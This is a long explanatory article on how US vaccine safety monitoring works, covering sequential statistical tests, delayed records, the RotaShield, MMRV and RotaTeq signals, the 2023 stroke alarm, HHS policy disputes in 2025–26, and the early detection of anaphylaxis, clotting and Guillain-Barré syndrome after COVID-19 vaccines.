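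Even with the higher threshold, a single early case can trigger an alarm. At a threshold of 3.30, it does so if fewer than about 0.014 cases were expected by then. Kulldorff and Silva consider this inappropriate for a vaccine already in general use and suggest requiring a minimum of three to six cases. Because one or two cases can then no longer trigger an alarm, analysts can use a lower threshold later without raising the overall risk of a false alarm. If a vaccine doubles the risk and monitoring ends at 20 expected cases, requiring at least three cases raises the chance of detection from 92% to 94% and makes the alarm come slightly earlier on average.

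Brief monitoring for a rare illness can reliably detect only a large increase in risk. If monitoring stops when one case would be expected without any vaccine effect, the chance of detecting a true doubling of risk is only 19%, although a tenfold increase would almost certainly be detected. This limitation applies to Guillain-Barré syndrome in the meningitis vaccine study, where the health plans had found no cases among vaccinated people by week 106. Davis credits the early results with reassuring federal agencies that vaccination could continue. Those results did make a large risk unlikely, but by the rule of three, no cases in 120,000 doses is compatible with a risk of up to 1 in 40,000, which would mean many cases of paralysis across millions of adolescents.

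### Records that arrive late

Even weekly tests often rely on older records. A hospital stay may not appear in a health plan's files until the hospital has sent its bill, which Lieu and colleagues warn could take several months at some plans. Yih (2013), in *Developing Methods for Timely and Frequent Data Accrual in Vaccine Safety Surveillance*, measured the delay at three organizations that supplied insurance records to Mini-Sentinel, an FDA monitoring system. It took six months after treatment for hospital claims to be at least 90% complete.

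Missing records make a vaccine look safer than it is. Each dose immediately raises the expected number of cases, but some of the actual cases have not yet reached the database. Recent doses cause a similar error, because people vaccinated two weeks ago have completed only a third of a six-week risk interval.

Yih gives an example of how to correct for both. Suppose analysts expect 10 cases in the six weeks after vaccination, but only two weeks have passed. They should expect 3.3 cases so far. Suppose also that a quarter of cases normally come from hospital wards, whose records are 5% complete, and three-quarters from emergency departments, whose records are 60% complete. The database then holds about 46% of the cases that have occurred, so the expected number falls to 1.5. Six cases on file would not seem unusual compared with 10, but compared with 1.5 they give a log likelihood ratio of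 about 3.8, higher than any threshold in the meningitis vaccine study.

*Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data* (Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2011) describes how the VSD made both corrections when it monitored influenza vaccines in the 2009–10 season. Most influenza vaccinations are given within a few months, so an analysis that waits for complete records may finish after the last dose. For other vaccines, the VSD has sometimes waited. Gandhi and colleagues cite studies that delayed each analysis by 12 weeks so that more records could arrive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers instead used past delays to estimate the share of records still missing.

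These corrections depend on a good estimate of the missing share, and records that have already arrived can also change. Yih compared successive files of seizures in young children after influenza vaccination. At one organization, all three cases in the earlier file were missing from the next file, five months later. Yih advised freezing the data and results of past tests so that later revisions could not affect the statistics.

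Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, find this unsatisfactory because it means keeping data that analysts know to be wrong. In their example, a study compares the 28 days after vaccination with the following 56. If the first four cases all fall in the first period, the analysts raise an alarm, because chance alone would produce that pattern only 1.2% of the time. If a correction then moves one case to the later period, the alarm was a mistake, because chance alone would put at least three of the four cases in the first period 11% of the time. Silva and Maro propose setting the thresholds at the outset to allow for a stated number of such errors.

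### Two replays of RotaShield

Davis's team published the first replay in 2005. They used five years of records from four health plans to reconstruct what analysts would have seen if the data had arrived weekly. They followed each week's vaccinated children for four weeks and compared them with children of similar ages before the vaccine came into use. The rise in intussusception became detectable after only 2,589 doses.

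Lieu and colleagues ran their own replay two years later, using the newer test on infants under eight months old with a threshold of 3.3. The log likelihood ratio crossed that threshold in May 1999, after the 16th week of surveillance.

The gap between these results is hard to measure because one is a number of doses and the other is a date. Davis's team placed their detection at about the time of the initial reports to VAERS, and Lieu and colleagues placed theirs at about the time officials were first recognizing further reports. VAERS received its first report in December 1998, so Davis's replay may have detected the problem weeks or months before Lieu's.

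The two teams used different tests. With the older one, analysts had to choose in advance what size of increase to look for, and the result could depend on their choice. When Davis's team monitored another childhood vaccine, the test produced an alarm if they looked for a doubling of risk but an all-clear if they looked for a 20% increase. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, developed the newer test to remove this guesswork. It checks for an increase of any size, which is safer when nobody knows what to expect. The older test can still be quicker if analysts guess well, though, and RotaShield's effect was very large.

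Luck probably mattered more than the choice of test. At the New York background rate CDC used in 1999, about 0.1 cases would occur in the four weeks after 2,589 doses. Two cases would give a log likelihood ratio of about 4.1, enough for an alarm. But if the vaccine caused one case per 10,000 infants, as the expert panel later concluded, 2,589 first doses would cause only a quarter of a case on average. Including background cases, the chance of two or more would be about 5%. Even at one case per 2,500 infants, CDC's highest early estimate, the chance would be less than one in three.

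A more typical figure would be around 30,000 doses. A risk of 1 in 10,000 raises the rate of intussusception over four weeks to nearly four times its usual level. For a fourfold increase, Kulldorff and Silva calculate that the newer test raises an alarm, on average, after enough doses that analysts would expect 1.2 cases at the usual rate. At the New York rate, that takes about 31,000 doses.

The 1999 figures from Northern California Kaiser fit this better than 2,589. Kaiser gave 16,627 doses, and two infants fell ill within three weeks of a dose. At the rate among Kaiser's unvaccinated infants, the expected number was 0.43. Comparing two cases with 0.43 gives a log likelihood ratio of 1.5, less than half the threshold. The test would have raised an alarm only if both infants had fallen ill before Kaiser had given about 5,900 doses.

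### Doses in the health plans and doses in the country

A figure such as 2,589 doses covers only the monitored health plans, so many more people will have been vaccinated elsewhere by the time a harm is detected. Wyeth's estimate of 1.5 million doses nationally by 1 June 1999 works out at about 90 for every dose at Northern California Kaiser.

The eight plans in the meningitis vaccine study had about 1.7% of US children under six. If plans of that size had used RotaShield at the national rate, the country would have given about 150,000 doses by the time the plans reached 2,589. By the time the plans reached 31,000, the national total would have been 1.8 million, more than Wyeth thought clinics had given by June. The alarm in the replay by Lieu and colleagues came somewhat sooner than this estimate implies, in May, when the national total was probably already above a million.

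A larger monitored population would have helped. The ten health plans in the later cohort study had vaccinated about 56,000 infants, so a weekly system covering all ten would probably have passed 31,000 doses well before the July suspension. An alarm requires the same number of monitored doses however many plans are included, but more plans reach that number sooner, so fewer doses are given elsewhere in the meantime. Kulldorff and Silva argue that this is why speed matters more in vaccine monitoring than in a trial, where a few weeks' delay affects only the participants.

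Rapid cycle analysis might have shortened the investigation more than it sped up the first alarm. CDC investigated for seven weeks before it advised a pause, and it still had no statistically significant result. An alarm from the VSD would have come with a count of vaccinated infants and a background rate from the same health plans, so officials could have started reviewing medical records immediately. At the average pace since licensure, stopping vaccination on the day of a May alarm would have prevented roughly 250,000 to 410,000 doses. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because someone would first have had to confirm the cases.

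The timing of an alarm would also have depended on how quickly the hospitals' records arrived. Both replays used old records, which had had years to become complete. Even a four-week delay would have moved the replay's 1 May alarm to 29 May, two days after CDC began its investigation.

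## What has weekly monitoring found since 2006, and how often was it wrong?

Weekly monitoring has a more mixed record on new vaccines than in the RotaShield replays, which tested it on a known harm. In the first three years, the VSD's analysts investigated ten signals and judged nine of them false. The tenth, a doubling of fever-related seizures after a combined childhood vaccine, was real and changed national advice.

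### Seizures after a combined vaccine

In September 2005 FDA licensed MMRV, a Merck vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) that replaces separate MMR and varicella injections with one. ACIP stated a preference for the combination in 2006. In the earlier trials, 21.5% of toddlers had a fever after MMRV, compared with 14.9% after the two separate injections (Su 2025, *Febrile Seizures following Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella (MMRV) vaccine*). Fever can set off a seizure in a young child. These febrile seizures usually last less than 15 minutes and rarely do lasting harm, and 2% to 4% of children have one by the age of five. The higher fever rate led CDC and Merck each to start a study.

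In CDC's study, analysts used weekly monitoring to watch for six outcomes, including seizures, among children aged 12 to 23 months in seven health plans during the 42 days after MMRV vaccination. They based the expected number of seizures on the plans' records of children who had received the older MMR vaccine. The seizure count first crossed the threshold in the week of 11 February 2007, according to Pediatric News (2008). After 25,779 doses, 59 children had had seizures, compared with 38 expected, for a log likelihood ratio of about 5.0.

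The weekly tests began only in 2007, about a year after the plans started giving the vaccine, so starting them earlier might have raised the alarm sooner.

The investigators next looked at when the seizures occurred. By the time the plans had given about 43,000 doses, 45 of the 93 seizures after MMRV had occurred on days 7 to 10. Seizures after the separate injections peaked on the same days, but at about half the rate. The clustering made a recording error an unlikely explanation, because better record-keeping would have raised the count on every day.

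CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* records that ACIP heard the results on 27 February 2008, just over a year after the signal, and withdrew its preference for MMRV the same day. The last part of the delay probably did little harm, because doctors were not using the vaccine by the time of the meeting. It was still unavailable in early 2010.

Klein, Fireman and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (2010), with 83,107 children who had received MMRV and 376,354 who had received the separate injections. On days 7 to 10 after vaccination, the seizure rate was 1.98 times as high with MMRV as with the separate injections (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). That is 4.3 extra febrile seizures per 10,000 doses, or one for every 2,300 children. They also compared those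 four days with later periods in the same children and got nearly the same ratio, 1.92. They described this as the first time anyone had confirmed a harm after a real-time active system detected it.

The original alarm also appears to have overstated the risk. At the final figure of 4.3 per 10,000, the first 25,779 doses would have caused about 11 extra seizures, but the analysts had counted 21 more than they expected. Estimates made when an alarm is raised tend to be too high, because a count is more likely to cross the threshold when chance has pushed it up.

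Merck's study ended with 31,298 children in each group and found a similar relative risk of 2.2 on days 5 to 12. Over the full 30 days after vaccination, the relative risk was only 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.7, so the 30-day result alone would not have revealed the harm.

Anyone who relied on trials would also have missed the increased risk of febrile seizures. A later review pooled 31 trials, with about 40,000 participants, and found no significant difference. The same reviewers found that the risk doubled in studies done after licensure, which covered more than 3.2 million children.

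In June 2009 ACIP advised that parents could choose either MMRV or separate injections for the first dose, and CDC told doctors to use separate injections unless the parents preferred MMRV. For the second dose, usually given at four to six years, ACIP generally preferred MMRV. Febrile seizures are less common at that age, and Merck's study found none on days 5 to 12 among 22,212 children who received MMRV as a second dose.

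### What a quiet result for RotaTeq could rule out

RotaTeq, Merck's successor to RotaShield, came into use in 2006, and the VSD's analysts watched for intussusception from the start. *Real-Time Surveillance to Assess Risk of Intussusception* (Belongia et al., 2010) covers the first two years and 207,621 doses. Five infants had a diagnosis code for intussusception within 30 days of a dose, compared with 6.75 expected.

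This was good evidence that RotaTeq was not as risky as RotaShield. If about two-fifths of the doses were first doses, roughly 80,000 infants had started the course. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would have added eight cases to the expected 6.75, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would have been well under 1%.

But the earlier study could easily have missed a smaller risk, and larger studies did find one. In 2014 Katherine Yih and colleagues, using FDA's Mini-Sentinel records of more than 500,000 first doses, estimated that RotaTeq caused about 1.5 cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, RotaTeq would have added only about one case in the earlier study. The same year, Weintraub and colleagues found six cases in the week after about 208,000 doses of Rotarix, GlaxoSmithKline's rival vaccine, compared with 0.7 expected. They estimated about 5 extra cases per 100,000 infants.

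Both risks are well below RotaShield's, and CDC kept the vaccines on the childhood schedule because they prevent far more hospital stays than they cause. The early RotaTeq monitoring was correct in finding no signal, but that did not rule out a risk, and one had been found by 2014.

### Nine false signals out of ten

*Active Surveillance for Adverse Events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviews the VSD's first three years of weekly monitoring. The VSD monitored five vaccines, with five to seven outcomes for each, in a population of 9.2 million. The monitoring produced ten signals. Investigators dismissed nine after internal investigation and took the other to outside officials, who eventually changed vaccination policy.

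Chance alone does not explain nine false signals. Five vaccines with five to seven outcomes each make 25 to 35 comparisons. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm over its whole run, we would expect one or two false alarms. Some outcomes may have been tested more than once, which would raise the number, but probably not to nine. Most of the false signals therefore came from faulty data or poor comparisons, which a higher statistical threshold does not fix.

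Yih and colleagues list several such causes. Background rates were sometimes imprecise, which is hard to avoid with rare illnesses. For example, if a health plan's past records contain four cases, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten, but the usual calculation treats four as exact. Some illnesses had become more common, or doctors had begun to record them differently. Some comparison groups were unsuitable, and some electronic codes were wrong.

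The investigators caught these errors by checking each signal before acting on it, as Lieu and colleagues had planned. They permanently fixed some causes of false signals but expect others to arise in any active system.

Only one signal in ten was real, but a false alarm that analysts resolve internally takes up only staff time, and missing a real harm is much worse. The same weekly data also let CDC answer quickly when worries about a vaccine arose elsewhere, a benefit not included in the review's count.

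A second confirmed signal came in the 2010–11 influenza season, when weekly monitoring detected more febrile seizures than expected in young children after influenza vaccination. Tse and colleagues (2012) confirmed the increase and found that the risk was highest when children received a pneumococcal vaccine at the same visit.

### The stroke signal of January 2023

The VSD's best-known doubtful alarm reached the public before anyone had resolved it. On 13 January 2023, CDC and FDA announced a signal for ischaemic stroke, the kind that a blocked artery causes, in people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's bivalent COVID-19 booster. (The bivalent booster targeted both the original virus and the Omicron variant.)

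Analysts had compared vaccinated people's stroke rate in the first three weeks after the dose with their rate in the following three weeks. Among roughly 550,000 older recipients, 130 had strokes in the first period, a rate nearly one and a half times that of the second. An unusually low count in weeks four to six would raise that ratio just as a harmful vaccine would. Stroke is also common at that age, so a modest bias can produce a gap of dozens of cases.

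CDC and FDA said they had found no increase in Medicare records, in a preliminary study of Veterans Affairs patients or in VAERS, and that other countries had not seen one. They thought a true risk was very unlikely and left their advice unchanged. They said they were publishing the signal to be open.

*Stroke Risk After COVID-19 Bivalent Vaccination Among US Older Adults* (Lu et al., 2024) then studied 11,001 Medicare patients who had a stroke after either company's bivalent vaccine. It compared the first six weeks with days 43 to 90, so the baseline did not include weeks four to six. It found no significant increase overall, but a small one, of about three strokes per 100,000 doses, among people who had received Pfizer's booster together with a high-dose or adjuvanted influenza vaccine. That increase appeared in weeks four to six, not when the VSD had seen its excess, and chance can produce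 such a result when researchers examine many subgroups.

The original alarm was therefore probably false, at least as a warning about the booster alone. Publishing it early may have led older people to put off a useful vaccine, but concealing it could have done more harm if the news had leaked or the risk had proved real.

### Harms that nobody put on the list

Weekly tests miss any harm that analysts did not list in advance. The clearest example is narcolepsy, a lasting disorder of sleep and wakefulness, which hardly anyone planning a vaccine study in 2009 would have thought to watch for. In 2010, researchers linked it to a swine flu vaccine used in Europe. *RFK Jr.'s Next Move* (2026), by the vaccine specialist Paul Offit, recounts this discovery and several others.

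Tree-based data mining tries to close this gap by searching thousands of diagnoses at once. It uses the way medical codes are arranged, in a tree whose branches divide into ever more specific diagnoses. "Febrile convulsion", for example, sits on the branch for convulsions, which belongs to a larger branch of neurological symptoms. The search has four steps:

1. Count the cases in every branch, from the broad groups down to the single diagnoses.
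2. In the version that also searches over time, count them again for every possible run of days after vaccination.
3. Calculate a log likelihood ratio for each combination and find the largest.
4. Shuffle the data at random, repeat the whole search and note the largest ratio that chance produces. Do this hundreds or thousands of times.

An alert requires a cluster in the real data to be stronger than the strongest cluster in at least 95% of the shuffled sets. The broad search that Li and colleagues ran on a meningitis vaccine covered about 2.2 million combinations of diagnosis and time window. Without this step, testing each combination at the ordinary 5% level could have made about 110,000 look significant by chance.

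Because the search is so broad, an illness has to stand out much more. If analysts expect one case, four would be significant in a single test, but they would need 11 if they corrected for 2.2 million separate tests. Many of the combinations overlap, so the shuffling method requires somewhat fewer cases than that. Even so, a rare harm will usually show up sooner if it is on a prepared list than in a broad search. Analysts also tend to run broad searches once, after many doses, rather than every week.

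The two methods therefore work best together. In the MMRV investigation, a weekly test first detected an increase in seizures over a 42-day window. The investigators then used a small version of the broad search, in which a program tested every window of up to 21 days for that single outcome. The strongest cluster was on days 8 to 10, when the seizure rate was 7.6 times as high as on other days.

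Neither method helps much with an illness that takes years to diagnose. Data mining can find an unexpected diagnosis only if it is already in the records and falls within the period searched.

### US monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has sharply criticized the systems that produced this record, which it runs. HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called it "outrageous that we don't have a surveillance system that functions", as BioSpace's *RFK Jr. Eyes Changes to Vaccines Injury Surveillance System to Deduce 'Culprit'* reported. He wanted to automate the collection of data on adverse events. In a statement to KFF Health News, in an article that POZ republished, his spokesperson, Emily Hilliard, described VAERS and the VSD as "designed to fail" and promised systems that would accurately measure both risks and benefits. She did not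 respond to a request for details.

This complaint is partly fair, since VAERS misses many events and the VSD covers a small share of the country. The claim that the monitoring is "designed to fail" is much harder to defend. The VSD detected the MMRV risk, which was too small for the trials to show, and its staff reported it to the committee that then changed the advice.

Access to the data has also caused conflict. Peter Marks, who led FDA's vaccine centre until 2025, says he was forced out partly because he tried to prevent Kennedy from having unrestricted access to VAERS, although he had offered to make the system more transparent, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*.

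In June 2025 Kennedy also dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and appointed new ones. According to TechTarget's *HHS restores defunct task force on childhood vaccine safety*, HHS revived a long-dormant task force on safer childhood vaccines. It is led by Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and includes senior officials from NIH, FDA and CDC.

In September 2025 the chair of the new ACIP asked CDC for the VSD data on febrile seizures after MMRV, and Su presented the figures that Klein and colleagues had published in 2010. In one of its first decisions, the committee voted to recommend a separate chickenpox vaccine for toddlers, and HHS announced on 6 October that CDC had added the change to its schedule. The evidence had barely changed since 2009, when an earlier committee left the choice to parents. Most families already chose separate injections, and MMRV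 made up about 15% of first doses, according to a CDC briefing. Ending that use would prevent perhaps 200 febrile seizures a year, but Su noted that combination vaccines mean fewer injections and higher coverage.

On 16 March 2026, a federal judge found that Kennedy had probably broken the law when he issued a new childhood schedule in January. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups had brought the case. The ruling also paused ACIP's recommendations, according to Georgetown CCF's *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026). The government appealed on 29 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*, and the order was still in force in late May.

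HHS meanwhile rewrote the committee's charter twice. The April version named mRNA vaccines as a focus for safety reviews. CIDRAP's *State of U.S. Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that the version Kennedy signed on 19 May dropped that focus, along with requirements for a toxicologist and a data scientist.

For a harm like the MMRV seizures, ACIP's standing matters as much as the statistics. In 2008 the analysts presented their result to the committee, which issued new advice the same day. Now that its standing is in dispute, a signal might reach officials just as fast, but a decision that doctors would follow might take longer. CDC and FDA can still issue their own warnings, as CDC did over RotaShield.

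Kennedy has also sought far more data. Seitz and Tahir (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records* that HHS was asking for identifiable patient records from the state networks through which hospitals and clinics exchange them. Kennedy said these records were key to studying vaccine safety, chronic disease and the cause of autism. Researchers have looked for a link between vaccines and autism for decades, and the medical establishment rejects the idea. In private meetings, some public health leaders doubted that the request was legal or that the data would be useful. HHS had not explained how it would protect patients' privacy.

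More records would speed up detection in principle, but an exchange, unlike a health plan, mainly holds records of people who have visited a participating clinic. A vaccinated child with no recorded seizure may not have had one, or may have gone to a hospital outside the network. Analysts would need to solve that problem to calculate rates as reliable as the VSD's.

On 8 October 2026 HHS announced a broader programme. Besides the proposal to pay doctors for VAERS reports, it includes an NIH clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination, a requirement that electronic health records capture adverse events, and a version of VAERS that accepts reports from a phone. Kennedy said patients deserved to be heard and called the plan a way to "earn back trust", according to CIDRAP's *HHS launches new major vaccine injury intuitive*. Offit replied that researchers had carefully investigated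 past concerns and confirmed several real harms. Jake Scott, the physician who criticised the payments in CIDRAP, welcomed easier reporting but objected that the clinic, like the payments, would collect claims of injury without verifying them. He argued that the RotaShield reports were useful because CDC followed them with proper studies.

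## Why were severe allergy and clotting after COVID-19 vaccines noticed so quickly?

US clinics began giving Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine on 14 December 2020, and within a week officials were discussing reports of anaphylaxis. Use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Janssen vaccine began on 2 March 2021. Six weeks later, CDC and FDA recommended a pause because six women had developed blood clots with low platelet counts. In both cases the evidence came from reports to VAERS rather than from weekly monitoring of health records. Guillain-Barré syndrome after the Janssen vaccine was probably more common than the clotting disorder, but FDA did not warn about it until 19 weeks after the first doses.

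### Anaphylaxis within minutes

The COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical Work Group (VaST), a group of outside experts and agency staff, first reviewed US safety data on 21 December 2020. In their history of the group, *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical (VaST) Work Group* (2024), Markowitz, Hopkins and colleagues report that it discussed 21 unverified cases of anaphylaxis at that meeting, after 1,893,360 first doses of Pfizer's vaccine, or 11.1 per million. The agencies' report, *Allergic Reactions Including Anaphylaxis After Receipt of the First Dose of Pfizer-BioNTech* (2021), gives the same figures but for the period up to 23 December, and by then all 21 cases had met a standard case definition. VaST probably saw an earlier count, and the history seems to give the final one instead.

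CDC physicians had screened 4,393 reports of every kind and picked out 175 that might describe a severe allergic reaction. They then called clinics and collected medical records. They classified 21 of the 175 as anaphylaxis, 86 as milder allergic reactions and 61 as not allergic, and could not classify the remaining seven. Of the 21 patients with anaphylaxis, 19 were women, 17 had a history of allergies, and none died.

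Nobody in the vaccine trials had anaphylaxis soon after a dose. That is unsurprising, because at a rate of 11 cases per million, we would expect only 0.2 cases in a trial with 20,000 vaccine recipients.

The timing made the link clear. Half the patients had symptoms within 13 minutes, and 18 of the 21 had them within half an hour. Even if one person in 1,000 had anaphylaxis from some other cause each year, which is a high estimate, only about 0.1 cases would begin by coincidence among 1.9 million people in the half-hour after a dose.

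Quick onset also removed most of the usual delay between illness and report. CDC advised clinics to watch recipients for 15 or 30 minutes, so many patients fell ill in front of staff who knew which vaccine they had just received. Britain had already reported cases after the same vaccine, and American clinicians were watching for more.

But the early rate was too high. By 18 January it had fallen to 5.0 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *Anaphylaxis mortality rates remain low for COVID19 vaccines*. In August 2021, VSD analysts who had checked medical records put it at about 5 per million for the two mRNA vaccines. The first estimate was based on only 21 cases, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval (about 7 to 17 per million) is above 5, so chance does not easily explain the whole difference. The agencies had warned that the rate was likely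 biased because publicity encouraged people to report and cases could reach officials faster than records of the doses given. The new precautions may also have prevented some reactions.

Officials did not pause vaccination. CDC told clinics to ask about past allergic reactions, keep epinephrine ready and treat anaphylaxis immediately, and FDA updated its warning for health care providers to cite this guidance. Because clinics could treat anaphylaxis on the spot, there was little reason to withhold the vaccine.

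### Six women with an unusual kind of clot

Platelets help blood clot, so a patient with too few normally tends to bleed. In March 2021, doctors in Europe described people who had both low platelets and dangerous clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, and several countries paused its use in the middle of the month. AstraZeneca's and Janssen's vaccines both use a modified adenovirus to carry genetic instructions into cells, so the European reports gave American officials a reason to look for the same illness after Janssen's vaccine.

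VAERS received six such reports after the Janssen vaccine between 19 March and 12 April. The patients were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after the dose. All had clots in the large veins that drain the brain, a condition called cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, and one died. The five who were tested for an antibody seen in the European patients were all positive. Janssen's trial had also included one case, in a 25-year-old man.

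VaST reviewed the reports on 12 April. CDC and FDA recommended a pause the next day, and CDC sent doctors an alert, *Cases of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia* (2021). CDC later named the illness thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome.

Accounts differ on how many people had received the vaccine by then. Markowitz and colleagues give 5.9 million doses, while Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, which announced the pause, give more than 6.8 million. The difference comes mainly from the cut-off date. Lee (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical (VaST) Subgroup Assessment*, paired the 5.9 million with VAERS data up to 10 April, whereas the joint statement's figure covers doses up to 12 April. Vaccination was moving fast enough that the totals for Pfizer and Moderna also rose by 3.2 million and 2.1 million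 between the two counts.

Even the higher figure was probably too low. The recorded total had reached 7.98 million by 21 April, more than a week into the pause. Clinics had probably given most of those additional doses before the pause and recorded them late.

### Why six cases were enough

CDC's Tom Shimabukuro presented an expected count to ACIP on 14 April. Between 0.5 and 2 people in every 100,000 develop a clot in these veins each year, according to the estimates in Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*. Women aged 20 to 50 had received 1,402,712 doses, and CDC assumed that an average of 20.5 days had passed since each. At a rate of 1 per 100,000, the expected number of cases was:

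1,402,712 × (1 ÷ 100,000) × (20.5 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.79

If 0.79 cases were expected, six or more would occur by chance about once in 5,800 tries, or about once in 180 at the highest background rate. The highest rate may suit this group best, because the condition is three times as common in women as in men and half the patients are under 37.

This comparison makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it was. Analysts chose the group after seeing who had fallen ill, and it excluded the youngest patient, who was 18. The same calculation for all 6.86 million doses gives a much less striking result.

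| Background rate per 100,000 people a year | Cases expected in women aged 20 to 50 | Cases expected in all Janssen recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 3.9 |
| 2.0 | 1.58 | 7.7 |

These figures cover every clot in the brain's large veins, and six among all recipients would not have been remarkable. The six cases stood out because the patients also had low platelets, which is unusual with such clots. After 182.6 million doses of the mRNA vaccines, VAERS had three reports of clots in these veins, and all three patients had normal platelet counts.

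The Janssen vaccine made up less than 4% of all doses. If the six cases with low platelets had been coincidences, equally likely after any dose, the chance of all six following a Janssen dose would have been less than 1 in 400 million. Differences between the people who received each vaccine don't plausibly explain a gap that large, and neither does any tendency of doctors who had read about the European cases to report Janssen cases more quickly.

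The VSD could not have detected this clotting risk. Its health plans had given only about 113,000 Janssen doses by mid-April and had found no cases. At the rate then reported to VAERS, only 0.1 cases would have been expected from that many doses.

Shimabukuro (2021), in *Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) following COVID-19 vaccination*, counted 28 cases by 7 May, all in people vaccinated before the pause. Six were men, but the rate was highest among women in their thirties, at 12.4 per million doses. At least 11 of the 28 patients were already in hospital when CDC sent its alert, so VAERS then held at most about half of the cases that doctors could have reported. That is still well above the fifth or less it held when CDC acted on RotaShield. Oliver (2021) reported 54 cases by the end of August, or 3.83 per million doses.

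### Was the pause justified?

The most urgent reason to act was that the usual treatment might make patients worse. Doctors normally give heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, but the new disorder resembled a rare reaction to heparin. Four of the first six patients had received the drug. Schuchat and Marks said the pause would help health care providers learn to recognize the illness and treat it differently.

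Doctors changed their practice after the alert, giving heparin to three of the 17 patients admitted afterwards, compared with nine of the 11 admitted before. These numbers do not show that the change saved lives, because none of the three patients who had died by early May had received the drug. An alert without a pause might also have changed treatment, although it would probably have attracted less attention.

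Stopping vaccination also prevented about six cases, by an estimate that uses the rate later reported and the 1.6 million or so doses clinics would have given in those ten days at their average pace since March. The pause did less harm than it would have if this had been the only vaccine, because many people could get an mRNA vaccine instead.

On 23 April ACIP voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning, and the agencies lifted the pause. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives the figures behind the vote. If clinics used the vaccine at half its earlier pace for six months, it would prevent 586 to 1,435 COVID-19 deaths and cause 26 cases of the clotting disorder.

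The balance was much closer for women aged 18 to 49. In this group, a million doses would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths over a month, and cause seven cases of the disorder. Three of the 15 patients known by then had died, so seven cases might mean one or two deaths. This calculation compared the Janssen vaccine with no vaccine. A young woman who could soon get an mRNA vaccine had little reason to accept the extra risk. The four members who voted no wanted stronger language about women under 50.

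The main objection to the pause was that it would frighten people away from vaccination. Many in Europe had raised the same objection, as Jain and Lorgelly (2022) recount in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*. Confidence in the Janssen vaccine did fall. MacNeil and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of people willing to take it dropped from 49% before the pause to 19% on 19 April, when 56% to 68% would still have accepted an mRNA vaccine. Clinics also used much less of it after the pause, giving about 46,000 doses a day from early May to the end of August, compared with about 160,000 before 13 April. Demand for all COVID-19 vaccines was falling by then, so the pause explains only part of this drop.

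The drop mattered most for people who were hard to reach for a second dose. Before the pause, many local vaccination programmes had reserved the single-dose vaccine for people who were homeless or could not leave home.

It is less clear whether the pause reduced vaccination overall. In one poll cited by MacNeil and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they were more likely to be vaccinated than a month earlier. In another, about half of unvaccinated respondents said the pause had made them less likely to accept any brand. The second result is more worrying because these respondents still had to decide whether to be vaccinated. However, poll answers given in a week of alarming news may not match what people later do.

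*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* used two large internet surveys from before, during and after the pause. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant was already rising before the pause, kept rising during it and then levelled off. Some rise would have occurred without the pause, because the people still unvaccinated become more hesitant on average as willing people get vaccinated. The researchers concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

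*Stemming the tide of distrust* classed a smaller group, 23% of unvaccinated respondents, as strongly influenced by the pause. These people also had more doubts about whether COVID-19 vaccines worked. The survey cannot show whether the pause caused those doubts or whether people who already had them took it as confirmation.

The pause hurt one brand badly, but there is only weak evidence that it prevented many vaccinations overall. Withholding the news could also have damaged confidence, because European doctors had already published similar cases.

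### Guillain-Barré syndrome took longer

On 14 June 2021, VaST reviewed 80 VAERS reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the Janssen vaccine. Weekly tests in the VSD had produced no overall signal, although confirmed cases were much more frequent after this vaccine than after the mRNA vaccines. VaST decided it needed more data, and VSD staff obtained more medical records. Two weeks later, VaST reported that VAERS had more cases than expected, and on 12 July FDA added a warning to the vaccine's fact sheets.

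By the end of June, VAERS had 100 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, according to ContagionLive's *CDC Says Serious Adverse Events Remain ‘Rare’ Following COVID-19 Vaccination*. Clinics had given nearly 13 million doses by early July, so the rate was about 8 reports per million doses. That was more than twice the rate for the clotting disorder at the time, but Guillain-Barré syndrome was harder to recognize as a vaccine harm because it also occurs without vaccination. At one or two cases per 100,000 people a year, between 15 and 29 cases would occur by chance in the six weeks after 13 million doses.

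The excess was still large, but reviewers had to check whether the cases were real. VSD staff reviewed 21 possible cases after Janssen doses and confirmed only 11. Symptoms also began later than with the other two harms, after a median of 13 days and in one patient after 75. Half of the patients in VAERS were 57 or older, and a doctor treating one of them would have had less reason to suspect the vaccine than a doctor treating a young woman with clots and almost no platelets.

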